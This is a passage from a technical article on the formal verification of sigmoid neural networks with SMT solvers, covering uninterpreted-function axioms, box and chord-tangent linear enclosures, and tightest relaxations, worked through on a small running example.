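Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018), in *Verisig*, showed that a single layer of sigmoids can be easier. Their idea is to replace each input by an exponential of it, which turns the sigmoids into quotients of polynomials. In the running example, let t = e^(−2x). Then

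h1 = 1/(1 + t) and h2 = 1/(1 + e · t).

The only exponential left in these equations is the constant e. Multiplying out shows that y > c holds exactly when

c·e·t² + (c(1 + e) − (e − 1))·t + c < 0.

For property B, c is 0.3. The discriminant of this quadratic is about −0.615, so the expression is never negative and the property holds. For property C, c is 0.24 and the discriminant is about 0.056. The expression is negative for t between about 0.452 and 0.814, which corresponds to the violations already found for x between about 0.103 and 0.397.

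The theorem of Ivanov and colleagues does not cover this network. It requires e^b to be rational for every hidden-layer bias b, with a similar condition on the input limits. By the Lindemann–Weierstrass theorem, e^b is irrational for every nonzero rational b, including this network's bias of −1. Ivanov and colleagues call their assumption mild because arbitrarily small changes to the parameters can satisfy it. Here, one such change would move the bias from −1 to −ln 2.718, or about −0.9999. But the proof would then apply to the altered network rather than the original, and no floating-point number equals the new bias.

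If all the weights, biases and input limits are rational, they don't need to be altered. Every constant of the form e^q in the formula is then an integer power of a single number, θ = e^(1/D), where D is a common denominator of the exponents. Tarski's method reduces the property to the signs of polynomials in θ with integer coefficients. Since θ is transcendental, such a polynomial is zero only if all its coefficients are zero. Otherwise, computing θ to enough digits always determines the sign. Verification is therefore decidable for such networks with one hidden layer, whether or not Schanuel's conjecture is true.

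This would be impractical for most trained networks, though. A weight of 0.1, stored as the 32-bit fraction 13421773/134217728, can produce a polynomial of degree 13,421,773. The method fails with a second hidden layer, because the formula then contains terms such as e^(1/(1+t)), which no power of t can replace. For deeper networks, Ivanov and colleagues prove decidability only by assuming Schanuel's conjecture.

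### Allowing an error tolerance

Ties no longer matter if the solver may be slightly wrong near the limit. Bournez and colleagues define a tolerant version of the problem, in which a user chooses a region of inputs, a region of forbidden outputs and a tolerance δ > 0. The algorithm must answer "yes" if some output comes within δ of the forbidden region, and "no" if every output stays more than 2δ away. It may give either answer in between.

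For property B, the forbidden outputs start at 0.3, and the highest real output is about 0.2449. The gap is about 0.055:

| δ | required answer | reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | no | the gap is larger than 2δ = 0.04 |
| 0.03 | either | the gap lies between 0.03 and 0.06 |
| 0.1 | yes | the gap is smaller than δ |

A "no" proves the property, because it means every output is more than δ away from the forbidden region, but a "yes" may be a false alarm, as it is for δ = 0.1. Delta-decision procedures, which relax the constraints of a formula by a small amount, use a similar idea.

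Bournez and colleagues prove that the tolerant problem is NP-complete, even for networks with at most six neurons in each hidden layer. The activation function must be continuous, must not be a polynomial, and must have a derivative that is nonzero and continuous at some point. Its values, and a bound on its steepness over any bounded interval, must also be computable in polynomial time. The sigmoid, tanh and GELU meet all these conditions.

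The tolerance makes proposed solutions easy to check. Given a candidate input with a short description, an algorithm computes the network's output to within δ/4 and accepts if the result lies within 1.5δ of the forbidden region. It therefore accepts whenever the true output is within δ of the region, because the computed output is then at most 1.25δ away, and rejects whenever the true output is more than 2δ away, because the computed output is then more than 1.75δ away.

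The problem is still hard, because small sigmoid networks can approximate ReLU networks closely enough, and exact ReLU verification is NP-complete. Bollig shows that the ReLU problem is hard by encoding a standard NP-complete problem in it, that of finding 0-or-1 inputs that satisfy every "or" condition in a list. For such inputs, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) is 1 if at least one of a, b and c is 1, and otherwise 0. Adding up one such term per condition gives the number of conditions exactly when all of them are satisfied.

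The tolerant problem also covers any property made of linear conditions, not just simple limits on one output, because such a property can be built into the network itself, as Isac and colleagues show. If the outputs must satisfy both p ≥ 0 and q ≥ 0, they add a new output, −ReLU(−p) − ReLU(−q), which is at least 0 exactly when both conditions hold. For a strict condition such as y > 0.3, they add an input ε between 0 and 1, excluding 0, and ask whether y − 0.3 − ε can be at least 0. The network grows only in proportion to the size of the property.

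Bournez and colleagues also have an undecidability result, but it concerns a ReLU network that repeatedly receives its own output as input, with no limit on the number of rounds. The result does not apply to a sigmoid network that runs once.

### What a solver has to give up

No solver is currently guaranteed to finish with an exact answer for every sigmoid network. Solvers can approximate the sigmoid, restrict the networks and properties they accept, or search for an exact answer and risk never finishing.

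An exact tie will probably rarely make a solver search forever on an individual trained network. This requires both a coincidence in the weights, such as the mirrored weights of σ(x) + σ(−x), and a limit that exactly equals the largest output. Running time is likely to be the bigger obstacle. Whoever writes the property can often avoid ties by leaving a margin. For the mirrored network, a solver that relies on numerical bounds alone cannot prove y ≤ 1, but it can prove y ≤ 1.001 by splitting the input range into finitely many pieces and computing a few digits on each.

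## Replacing the sigmoid with an uninterpreted function

The simplest way to stay within theories that solvers can decide is to leave out the sigmoid's values altogether. The formula then requires only that both hidden neurons apply the same function f, whatever that function is. In the file for the running example, the logic changes to QF_UFLRA and three lines fill the gap:

```
(set-logic QF_UFLRA)

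(declare-fun f (Real) Real)
(assert (= h1 (f z1)))
(assert (= h2 (f z2)))
```

The `declare-fun` line introduces f as a function that takes one real number and returns another. Sigmoid neurons in every layer use this same symbol. Because tanh(z) = 2σ(2z) − 1, tanh neurons can use it too, with tanh(z) written as 2·f(2z) − 1.

*Satisfiability Modulo Transcendental Functions via Incremental Linearization* (Cimatti, Griggio and colleagues, 2018) also starts by replacing the exponential and sine functions with uninterpreted functions. It then constrains these with tangent and secant lines where a solution turns out to be false.

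### Why unsat carries over and sat does not

A solution of the new formula assigns values to the variables and a function to f. Because f can be σ, the formula is an enclosure of the real network, so an unsat result proves the property for that network. It also proves the property for the network with any other activation function in place of the sigmoid.

A sat result is much weaker, because the solver is free to pick f. For property A (y ≥ 0), it could return this:

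```
x = 0      z1 = 0      z2 = −1
f(0) = 0   f(−1) = 1
y = −1
```

Solvers print f as a complete function, which here might be "0 at 0, and 1 everywhere else". The sigmoid is a different function and property A is true, so this counterexample is spurious.

### What congruence alone can prove

The one rule for f is *congruence*: equal inputs give equal outputs. It is enough to prove that reordering the hidden neurons of a network leaves its output unchanged. Take a copy of the running example with its two neurons swapped:

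```
w1 = 2x − 1      g1 = f(w1)
w2 = 2x          g2 = f(w2)
v  = g2 − g1
```

To prove that the two networks always agree, we ask the solver for an x with y ≠ v. It finds the contradiction in three steps:

| step | rules used | conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | arithmetic | z1 = w2 and z2 = w1 |
| 2 | congruence | h1 = g2 and h2 = g1 |
| 3 | arithmetic | y = v, which contradicts y ≠ v |

The solver needs both linear arithmetic and the theory of uninterpreted functions, so it runs a separate procedure for each. The two procedures exchange equalities between the variables they share. This is the *Nelson–Oppen method*, which Greg Nelson and Derek Oppen published in 1979.

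The method first separates the theories by assigning variables to the parts of mixed expressions. In *Nelson-Open Theory Combination*, Zeljić (2019) gives the example f(f(x) − f(y)) = a, which becomes f(e1) = a, e1 = e2 − e3, e2 = f(x) and e3 = f(y). A network file needs little of this, because each neuron already has its own variables.

According to Zeljić, the method always reaches the right answer if the theories share no symbol except "=" and both are *stably infinite*, meaning that any satisfiable quantifier-free formula also has a solution in an infinite domain. Linear real arithmetic and uninterpreted functions meet both conditions, so the combined problem is decidable.

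They are also *convex*, meaning that if some facts imply that at least one of several equalities holds, they imply a particular one of them. Integer arithmetic is not convex. If a is a whole number from 1 to 2, b = 1 and c = 2, then a equals b or c, but these facts don't determine which, so the solver has to try both. According to *Combining Theory Solvers* (Bjørner, 2025), combining two convex theories multiplies their joint running time by at most a factor of order n³, where n is the size of the formula. Without convexity, the factor can grow to 2^(n²). These bounds apply to lists of conditions that must all hold, so any "or" in the formula adds more cases. In practice, Z3 often finds a candidate solution for one theory, passes on the equalities that happen to hold in it, and backtracks if they cause a conflict elsewhere.

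Congruence can also justify merging two neurons, but only if their incoming weights and biases are exactly equal. If the weight in w2 were 2.0001 instead of 2, the outputs of the two sigmoid networks would differ by at most 0.000025. The solver could still set x = 1, f(2) = 0 and f(2.0001) = 1, so it could not even prove that the outputs differ by less than 0.5.

In the running example, the two pre-activations always differ by 1, so congruence never applies. The solver can give h1 and h2 any values, and the formulas for properties A, B and C are all satisfiable.

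### Adding the sigmoid's properties one at a time

We can rule out many unsuitable functions by adding *axioms*, conditions on f that are true of the sigmoid. The argument for unsat still works because f can still stand for σ. Cimatti and colleagues do this for the exponential function, with axioms such as "exp(x) is positive" and "exp(x) is 1 exactly when x is 0".

The sigmoid's range gives the first axiom, 0 < f(z) < 1. For the two neurons, this means

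```
(assert (and (< 0.0 h1) (< h1 1.0)))
(assert (and (< 0.0 h2) (< h2 1.0)))
```

The output y = h1 − h2 now lies strictly between −1 and 1. Property A remains unproved, because h1 = 0.1 and h2 = 0.9 are still allowed.

The sigmoid also rises everywhere, so the neuron with the larger pre-activation has the larger activation:

```
(assert (= (< z1 z2) (< h1 h2)))
(assert (= (< z2 z1) (< h2 h1)))
```

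The "=" between two statements means that both are true or both are false. With this monotonicity axiom, the solver can prove property A. The negated property, y < 0, means h1 < h2, which by the first line implies z1 < z2. But z1 is always z2 + 1, so the solver returns unsat. The second line also rules out y = 0, so y now lies strictly between 0 and 1.

The two axioms still do not prove property B (y ≤ 0.3), because the spurious counterexample with x = 0, h1 = 0.9 and h2 = 0.1 satisfies both. Adding the axiom f(0) = 1/2 removes this counterexample, because z1 is 0 there and h1 must be 1/2. Together with monotonicity, the new axiom implies that an activation is above 1/2 exactly when its pre-activation is positive. It follows that y is below 1/2 if x ≤ 0, because h1 is then at most 1/2, and also if x ≥ 1/2, because h2 is then at least 1/2. For x between 0 and 1/2, however, h1 is above 1/2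 and h2 is below it, so y can still be anything between 0 and 1.

The last axiom, the symmetry f(−z) = 1 − f(z), implies that the running example gives the same output at x and at 1/2 − x. Replacing x with 1/2 − x turns the pre-activations z1 and z2 into −z2 and −z1, so the output becomes (1 − h2) − (1 − h1), which equals the original h1 − h2. For the mirrored network y = σ(x) + σ(−x), symmetry gives y = 1, which proves y ≤ 1 in one line.

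Property B does not follow even from all four axioms together. The function σ(10z) satisfies them all, since it lies between 0 and 1, increases everywhere, has the same symmetry as the sigmoid and equals 1/2 at 0. With this function in place of the sigmoid, the running example outputs about 0.987 at x = 0.25. The axioms do not limit how steep the curve is, so they allow outputs arbitrarily close to 1.

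A proof of B therefore needs a number. One that fits the uninterpreted function well is the slope bound of 1/4, written as a condition on pairs:

if z1 ≥ z2, then h1 − h2 ≤ (z1 − z2)/4.

The condition is linear, and because z1 − z2 is always 1, it gives y ≤ 0.25, which proves B. No tighter bound follows from the axioms, because some functions that satisfy all of them follow the line 1/2 + z/4 near 0. The solver therefore cannot prove the true property y ≤ 0.246, and for the false property C (y ≤ 0.24) it may return an input that does not actually violate C.

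### One quantified axiom or one condition per pair

The monotonicity lines above cover only z1 and z2. Writing the axiom once for all numbers looks more natural:

```
(assert (forall ((a Real) (b Real))
  (=> (< a b) (< (f a) (f b)))))
```

The logic must now be UFLRA rather than QF_UFLRA, and the solver must choose which numbers to substitute for a and b. For property A, it only needs a = z2 and b = z1 to reach a contradiction. For property B without the slope bound, however, the formula has a solution. Bansal, Reynolds and colleagues explain in *On Deciding Local Theory Extensions via E-matching* (2015) that in such cases the part of the solver that handles quantifiers cannot determine when it has tried enough instances. The solver may keep generating them forever, or give up and return "unknown".

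The alternative is to write out the condition for each pair of neurons, without the quantifier. A network with n sigmoid neurons has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the running example has 1 and a network with 500 neurons has 124,750. The digit-recognition network of Grundt and colleagues has 588 hidden neurons and would need 172,578 conditions, or 95,746 if they are limited to pairs within the same layer. An unsat result is still correct when conditions are left out, but the solver may return a spurious counterexample to a property it could prove with all of them.

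Writing out all the pairs loses nothing, even though the quantified axiom also covers numbers that no neuron receives. In *Hierarchic Reasoning in Local Theory Extensions*, Sofronie-Stokkermans (2005) proved a general result which implies that, for monotone functions over the real numbers, those extra numbers are never needed to produce a contradiction.

Any solution of the pair conditions can be extended to a solution of the quantified axiom. Each neuron in the pair solution can be plotted as a point, with its pre-activation z on the horizontal axis and its activation h on the vertical axis. These points rise from left to right. We can join neighbouring points with straight lines, then continue the curve towards 0 on the left and towards 1 on the right without reaching either. This gives a function that rises everywhere and stays between 0 and 1, as the axiom requires. Therefore, if the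 quantified version is unsat, the pair version is unsat too.

Sofronie-Stokkermans calls an extension of a theory *local* if refuting a formula only requires applying the new axioms to terms that already occur in the formula or the axioms. Her theorem shows that an extension is local if partly defined functions can be filled in, as in the drawing. It applies to axioms, such as monotonicity, in which the arguments of f are variables and no variable occurs in two different applications of f. In a later paper, *On combinations of local theory extensions* (2008), she gives the condition for functions defined at only finitely many points, which is all a finite formula needs, and adds upper bounds on f.

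Bansal and colleagues note that strict monotonicity, with < instead of ≤, is local over linear real arithmetic but not over the integers. For example, f(0) = 0 and f(2) = 1 satisfy the pair condition, but f(1) would have to be an integer between 0 and 1, and there is none. This problem doesn't arise over the reals because there is always another real number between any two different ones.

The symmetry axiom does not have the required form, because −z is not a plain variable. The graph can still be drawn if the file also contains f(−z) for every neuron, since the points and their mirror images are then symmetric. This doubles the number of terms. For 500 neurons, it raises the number of pairs to 499,500, although about half of the resulting conditions repeat others in mirrored form.

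Once the file contains the monotonicity conditions for every pair, congruence is redundant. If z1 = z2, the conditions give h1 ≤ h2 and h2 ≤ h1, so h1 = h2. *Parametric Systems* (2019) shows the same redundancy in an example with two monotone functions. We can then delete f from the file, keep the conditions on z1, z2, h1 and h2, and return to QF_LRA.

The number of conditions remains a problem for large networks, because each one may force the solver to consider separate cases for which pre-activation is larger. Bounds on the pre-activations remove some of these cases, because if one neuron's whole range lies above another's, a single inequality between their activations is enough. A solver can also add conditions only when it needs them. Cimatti and colleagues check each candidate solution and add a monotonicity condition for a pair only if the candidate violates it. Bansal and colleagues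 also generate instances during the search. In their experiments on programs that manipulate linked data structures, generating every instance in advance often took far too much computation.

### Axioms with machine-checked proofs

A false axiom can make the solver "prove" false properties. For example, someone used to tanh might write f(−z) = −f(z), which is false for the sigmoid. This axiom contradicts the range axiom, which makes both f(z) and f(−z) positive, so every query returns unsat. Running the file without the negated property exposes the mistake, because the result is still unsat.

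Other mistakes are harder to detect. If the slope bound is 1/5 instead of 1/4, the file without the negated property is still satisfiable, but the solver proves y ≤ 0.2 for a network whose output reaches 0.2449.

It therefore helps to take the axioms from a source that has already checked them. Bryant, Woodcock and Foster (2025), in *The Sigmoid Function and the Universal Approximation Theorem*, provide a library of proofs about the sigmoid in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof by computer. It covers all the facts used above:

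| fact | name in the library |
|---|---|
| 0 < σ(z) < 1 | `sigmoid_range` |
| if a < b, then σ(a) < σ(b) | `sigmoid_strictly_increasing` |
| σ(0) = 1/2 | `sigmoid_at_zero` |
| σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z) | `sigmoid_symmetry` |
| the slope is above 0 and at most 1/4 | `sigmoid_derivative_range` |
| tanh(z) = 2σ(2z) − 1 | `tanh_sigmoid_relationship` |

The first four can go into an SMT file almost unchanged. The slope bound on pairs also requires the mean value theorem, which turns a bound on the slope at every point into a bound on the rise between two points. The library also contains proofs that the sigmoid curves upward to the left of 0 and downward to the right, which determines whether a tangent line lies below or above the curve.

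*Formal Analysis of the Sigmoid Function* (Bryant et al., 2025), which describes the library, says that nobody had previously formalized these properties comprehensively in a proof assistant. Isabelle checks the lemmas but not the SMT file, so anyone who copies the lemmas into that file still has to get the signs, constants and inequality directions right.

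## Enclosing the sigmoid between steps or straight lines

The axioms for an uninterpreted function describe the sigmoid's general shape but contain almost none of its values. Tighter proofs need lower and upper bounds on σ(z) over each interval of z, given by either two constants or two straight lines. These bounds use only linear arithmetic, so the file's logic is QF_LRA again. The sigmoid always lies between them, so an unsat result still proves the property for the real network.

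### Boxes

The simplest limits come from cutting the range of z into short cells. Because the sigmoid rises, its values over a cell from l to u lie between σ(l) and σ(u). On the graph, these limits form a box around that piece of the curve. Albarghouthi gives this encoding for any monotonic function, with one implication per cell:

if l ≤ z ≤ u, then σ(l) ≤ h ≤ σ(u).

For the cell from 0.5 to 0.625, the line in the file is

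```
(assert (=> (and (<= 0.5 z1) (<= z1 0.625))
            (and (<= 0.6224 h1) (<= h1 0.6514))))
```

The exact limits are about 0.62246 and 0.65136. The file rounds the lower limit down and the upper limit up, so the box contains every true value.

The slope of the sigmoid never exceeds 1/4, so a box of width w is at most w/4 high. In the running example, this is enough to prove property B (y ≤ 0.3) once the boxes are narrow enough. Suppose the cells start at multiples of w, and 1 is also a multiple of w. If z1 lies between a and a + w, then z2 lies between a − 1 and a − 1 + w. The boxes allow h1 to be as high as σ(a + w) and h2 as low as σ(a − 1). The limit on y is therefore the sigmoid's rise over a distance of 1 + w instead of 1:

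| width w | boxes per neuron | largest y that the boxes allow | property B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | σ(1) − σ(−0.5) ≈ 0.3535 | inconclusive |
| 0.25 | 16 | σ(0.75) − σ(−0.5) ≈ 0.3016 | inconclusive |
| 0.125 | 32 | σ(0.625) − σ(−0.5) ≈ 0.2738 | proved |

The proof at width 0.125 depends on how the file encodes the edges between cells. At z1 = 0.5, two implications apply at once, so h1 must lie in both boxes, which leaves only σ(0.5) apart from rounding. If the boxes are instead joined by "or", so that z1 and h1 lie in the first box, or in the second, and so on, the solver can choose either box at a shared edge. At x = 0.25 it can take the higher box for h1 and the lower box for h2, which gives y ≈ 0.3027, so the proof fails. Leaving the right-hand edge out of each cell fixes this.

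Forgetting a cell also does more harm in an "or" list than in a set of implications. With implications, h is unrestricted in the gap, so the worst outcome is a spurious counterexample. An "or" list rules out every input that leads into the gap, so the solver may "prove" a property that one of those inputs violates.

Albarghouthi describes how a solver handles such formulas with a method called DPLL(T). One part treats each inequality as a true-or-false symbol and picks a combination that satisfies the "or" conditions. A second part, here the simplex method, checks whether real numbers can satisfy the chosen inequalities together. If they can't, the solver adds a condition that blocks the combination and picks another. For example, z1 can't be between 0.5 and 0.625 while z2 is between 0 and 0.125, because z1 is always z2 + 1. Each neuron has 32 boxes, and this equation rules out nearly all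 of the 1,024 possible pairs.

### Pulina and Tacchella's robot arm

*An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (Pulina and Tacchella, 2010) used boxes to verify sigmoid networks well before ReLU solvers such as Reluplex. Each box has width p and height p/4. Its bottom is the sigmoid's value at the left edge of the cell, and its top is always p/4 higher. The fixed height makes little difference in the steep middle of the curve. In the running example, p = 0.125 gives y ≤ 0.2762 instead of 0.2738. In the flat parts, the boxes are much taller than necessary. From z = 3 to 3.125, the sigmoid rises by about 0.005, but the box is 0.031 high.

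Pulina and Tacchella's test case was an industrial robot arm. A network with three hidden neurons received six joint angles and predicted the position of the arm's end along one axis. All 141 training examples had positions between −0.35 and 0.35 metres, and they wanted to prove that the predictions also stayed in a safe range. Their tool, NeVer, passed the boxes to HySAT, a forerunner of the solver iSAT.

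NeVer starts with p = 0.5. If HySAT finds a counterexample, NeVer runs the real network on it. If the violation is genuine, the search ends. If the counterexample is spurious, NeVer divides p by 1.1 and starts again with smaller boxes for every neuron. Pulina and Tacchella call this refinement "triggered" by the counterexample rather than guided by it, because the counterexample does not affect where the boxes shrink.

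The tool proved that the predictions stay within ±0.575 metres. The proof took 11 rounds and about 6 seconds, and p had shrunk to about 0.19 by the end. The proved range was about 64% wider than the range of the training data. Most of the excess came from the network itself rather than from the boxes, since the tool found a genuine violation for ±0.55.

Starting with small boxes turned out to be very expensive. Pulina and Tacchella checked the easy range of ±0.65, which needs only one round, with three values of p:

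| p | HySAT's time | clauses in HySAT's internal formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.13 seconds | 2,501 |
| 0.05 | 30 seconds | 29,322 |
| 0.005 | about 27 hours | 443,400 |

They also used spurious counterexamples to improve the network. They added one to the training data, labeled with the correct position from a simulator, and trained a new network, for which they could prove a range of ±0.4. After adding a second, they could prove ±0.355. Ten control networks, each trained with one random extra example instead, reached only ±0.47 to ±0.6 in the first round. An automatic version without the simulator used the network's own output as the label and reached ±0.45. Retraining did not always help, and sometimes NeVer could no longer prove a range it had proved before.

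The blog post *Thoughts on “An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks”* questions how useful the property is, since a program can clamp its output to the safe range. It adds that the arm's position can be calculated from the joint angles without a network. Both are fair objections to the case study, but not to the encoding, which works for any property made of linear conditions.

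The bigger problem was scaling to larger networks. Tacchella (2011), in *Checking Safety of Neural Networks with SMT Solvers*, found the encodings hard for the best solvers of the time, and Pulina and Tacchella (2012) then compared solvers extensively. They could handle networks with at most 20 hidden neurons. Even with only 32 boxes per neuron, a network of that size has 32^20, or about 10^30, combinations of boxes.

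### Chords and tangents

Sloping lines follow the curve more closely than flat steps, so the enclosure needs far fewer pieces. The useful lines are chords, which join two points of the curve, and tangents, which touch the curve at one point and have the same slope there.

Which of them lies above the curve depends on how the curve bends. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) gives the second derivative of the sigmoid as

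σ″(z) = σ(z)(1 − σ(z))(1 − 2σ(z)).

The sigmoid's second derivative is positive to the left of 0, where the curve bends upward, and negative to the right, where it bends downward. The point at 0, where the bending changes direction, is the inflection point.

| range of z | line below the curve | line above the curve |
|---|---|---|
| left of 0 | tangent | chord |
| right of 0 | chord | tangent |

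From z = 0 to z = 1, for example, the chord has a slope of about 0.231. A tangent with the same slope touches the curve at about z = 0.566. With outward rounding, the two lines become

```
(assert (=> (and (<= 0.0 z1) (<= z1 1.0))
            (and (<= (+ 0.5 (* 0.231 z1)) h1)
                 (<= h1 (+ 0.5071 (* 0.231 z1))))))
```

The band between these lines is 0.0071 high. A single box over the same cell would be 0.231 high.

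The height of such a band has a simple upper limit. At a point z between l and u, the gap between the curve and its chord is

(z − l)(u − z)/2 · |σ″(t)|

for some t between l and u. The product (z − l)(u − z) is largest halfway along, where it equals w²/4 for a cell of width w. The second derivative is largest in size at z ≈ ±1.317, points that *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) gives as ±log((3 + √3)/(3 − √3)). Its size there is √3/18, or about 0.0962. A chord over width w is therefore off by at most

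w²/8 × 0.0962.

The tangent parallel to the chord touches the curve where the gap between the chord and the curve is largest, so the limit on that gap also applies to the height of the band between the two lines.

Halving the width of a cell halves the height of a box but divides the chord's error by about four. The difference becomes large when the enclosure has to be tight. For z between −8 and 8, with cells of equal width, the formulas give:

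| height of the enclosure | boxes | chords, each with a parallel tangent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 400 | 18 |
| 0.001 | 4,000 | 56 |
| 0.0001 | 40,000 | 176 |

The numbers of chords are all even, so 0 always falls on the boundary between two cells and no chord crosses the inflection point there.

One box on each side is enough beyond ±8. Since σ(−8) is about 0.000335, the file can constrain h to lie between 0 and 0.000336 whenever z ≤ −8, and between 0.999664 and 1 whenever z ≥ 8. The running example doesn't need these two boxes because its pre-activations stay between −3 and 2.

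Boxes of equal width are wasteful because most of them cover flat parts of the curve. Cutting wherever the sigmoid reaches 0.001, 0.002, 0.003 and so on gives boxes of equal height, and 1,000 of them cover the whole number line. That is a quarter of the 4,000 above but still far more than 56.

In the running example, cells of width 1 with two lines each are already enough to prove more than property B. The largest output that they allow occurs when z1 is between 0 and 1 and z2 is between −1 and 0. There the lines give

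h1 ≤ 0.5071 + 0.231·z1 and h2 ≥ 0.4929 + 0.231·z2.

Since z1 − z2 = 1, the output is at most 0.0142 + 0.231 = 0.2452. This proves y ≤ 0.246, which the axioms and the slope bound could not prove. The proof uses four cells per neuron, while boxes would need roughly 870.

### One pair of lines over the whole range

A file can also avoid cells by using one lower line and one upper line for each neuron's whole range. This removes the implications, so the sigmoids no longer create cases for the solver to try. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) notes that several pieces can be more precise than one pair of lines. But *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains that the number of constraints grows exponentially when a tool passes piecewise bounds from layer to layer, so most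 tools based on linear bounds use one pair.

When the range lies entirely on one side of 0, the table of chords and tangents above still applies. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) uses these rules too. A range that contains 0 needs more care, because the curve may cross its own chord. Zhang and colleagues compare the slope of the chord with the slope of the curve at both ends:

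- If the curve is steeper than the chord at the right end and flatter at the left end, the chord lies above the curve. The lower line is a tangent.
- If the curve is steeper at the left end and flatter at the right end, the chord lies below the curve. The upper line is a tangent.
- If the curve is flatter than the chord at both ends, the chord crosses the curve, so both lines have to be tangents.

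The range of z2, from −3 to 1, is an example of the first case. The chord's slope is 0.171, and the curve's slope is 0.045 at the left end and 0.197 at the right. The range of z1, from −2 to 2, is an example of the third case. The chord's slope is 0.190, but the curve's slope is 0.105 at both ends.

A tangent over a range that contains 0 must also clear the part of the curve that bends the other way. One way to find an upper line is to start from the left end of the curve and draw the line that just touches the curve to the right of 0. For z1, this line starts at z = −2, touches the curve at about z = 0.917 and has a slope of about 0.204. By symmetry, a line with the same slope touches the curve from below at about z = −0.917, and it stays below the curve over the whole range of z2. Rounded outward, the two lines are

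```
(assert (<= h1 (+ 0.528 (* 0.204 z1))))
(assert (>= h2 (+ 0.472 (* 0.204 z2))))
```

Subtracting them gives y ≤ 0.056 + 0.204(z1 − z2) = 0.26, which proves property B with two inequalities instead of 64 boxes. The proof doesn't need the other two lines, below h1 and above h2, because property B limits y only from above.

Anyone can check such lines by hand. *Certified but Private* (2026), which builds cryptographic proofs about networks whose weights stay secret, shows that four points are enough to check a pair of lines for an S-shaped function. The reason is that the gap between a line and the curve can be smallest only at an end of the range or where the line and curve have equal slopes. For the upper line above, the values are:

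| z1 | upper line | sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.1200 | 0.1192 |
| 0.917 | 0.7151 | 0.7144 |
| 2 | 0.9360 | 0.8808 |

A line is valid only over the range for which it was checked. At z = −3, the upper line for h1 is −0.084, which is below the sigmoid. Using it for h2 would exclude true values and make the encoding unsound. In deeper networks, the ranges of later neurons depend on the enclosures of earlier ones, so an error in an early range can invalidate every line after it.

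### What "tightest" means

There are usually many valid lines, and tools choose between them in different ways. The verification tool VeriNet picks the line with the smallest area between it and the curve. For a given range, this area depends only on the line's height at the midpoint, so the best upper line is the one that is lowest there. For single neurons, Zhang and colleagues instead propose requiring the upper line to meet the curve at the right end of the range and the lower line to meet it at the left end, so that neither line goes beyond the values the sigmoid takes on that range. Among such lines, they choose those with the smallest area.

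Neither rule always gives the best result for the whole network. Zhang and colleagues show this with a small network that has two sigmoid neurons, both with pre-activations from −2 to 2, and whose output should always be positive. The running example, where the goal is y ≤ 0.3, gives the opposite ranking:

| choice of lines | output range in Zhang and colleagues' example | limit in the running example |
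|---|---|---|
| smallest area | −0.079 to 6.073, no proof | y ≤ 0.274, proof |
| meeting the curve at the ends | 0.177 to 5.817, proof | y ≤ 0.653, no proof |
| best for the network | 0.307 to 5.693, proof | y ≤ 0.259, proof |

The smallest-area lines lie too far from the sigmoid at the ends of the range. At z = 2, the upper line allows an activation of 0.935, although the sigmoid reaches only 0.881. In Zhang and colleagues' example, this excess is enough to make the proof fail. In the running example, the two pre-activations always rise and fall together, so it matters most that the upper line for h1 and the lower line for h2 have similar slopes, which nearly cancel when h2 is subtracted from h1. Lines that meet the curve at the ends have slopes of 0.105 and 0.045 here, and they run far above and below the middle of the curve, where the output is largest.

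Zhang and colleagues found the same inconsistency in larger networks. They compared three tools on 20 sigmoid networks by how much the input could change while each tool could still prove that the classification stays the same. VeriNet did best on 13 networks and DeepCert on the other 7, though the differences between the two were small.

They therefore call a set of lines *network-wise tightest* if no other set gives a narrower range for any output. For one hidden layer, a gradient search can find such lines efficiently. With more layers, the problem becomes non-convex, so a search can get stuck on lines that are only locally the best. However, their rule for single neurons also gives the tightest lines for the network if the weights after the first layer are never negative and each input's first-layer weights all have the same sign. Where they could prove that their lines were the tightest,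 they could certify input changes up to 251% larger than the competing tools could. On convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition, the improvement was up to 122%.

Two later papers search for better lines in deeper networks without a guarantee of finding the best. *Automated Design of Linear Bounding Functions for Sigmoidal Nonlinearities in Neural Networks* (König, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) starts from CROWN, a framework that passes linear bounds through a network. CROWN searches for each neuron's tangent point separately. König and colleagues tune two numbers for the whole network: the point where every search starts, and the factor by which the point moves until the line is valid. An automatic configuration tool tries different values and keeps those that give the best bound on the output. This raised the lower bound by 25% on average across several robustness benchmarks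 and certified some previously unsolved cases.

Chevalier, Starkenburg and Dvijotham (2024), in *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification*, give every neuron its own adjustable slope. They derive a formula for the height of the tangent with slope α. The curve has this slope at

z = ±arccosh(1/(2α) − 1),

with the plus sign for upper lines and the minus sign for lower lines. The line's value at 0 is then β = σ(z) − αz. For α = 0.204 and the plus sign, this gives z ≈ 0.917 and β ≈ 0.5274, which is the upper line used for property B before rounding. Because β follows directly from α, a gradient search can adjust the slopes of all the lines together and keep each one touching the curve. It must also keep each slope within limits, calculated beforehand from the neuron's range, so that the line does not cut through the curve elsewhere.

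*Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) extends adjustable lines to other activation functions, such as Mish. Its method fits a piecewise-linear function to the activation function, turns that fit into lower and upper envelopes, and derives the adjustable lines from the envelopes. The paper likewise notes that the best lines for each neuron may not give the best bound for the network.

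The choice between the smallest-area lines and the lines that meet the curve at the ends matters less in an SMT file, which can include several lines for the same neuron. The solver must satisfy all of them, so using both pairs bounds the neuron at least as tightly as either pair alone. Each extra line makes the linear problem larger but adds no cases.

In the running example, no set of lines for the individual neurons, however large, can prove an upper bound on y below about 0.2587 over the full ranges of z1 and z2. Proving the true property y ≤ 0.25 therefore requires splitting the ranges into cells or adding a condition that links the two neurons, such as the slope bound on pairs.

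### Step envelopes in 2026

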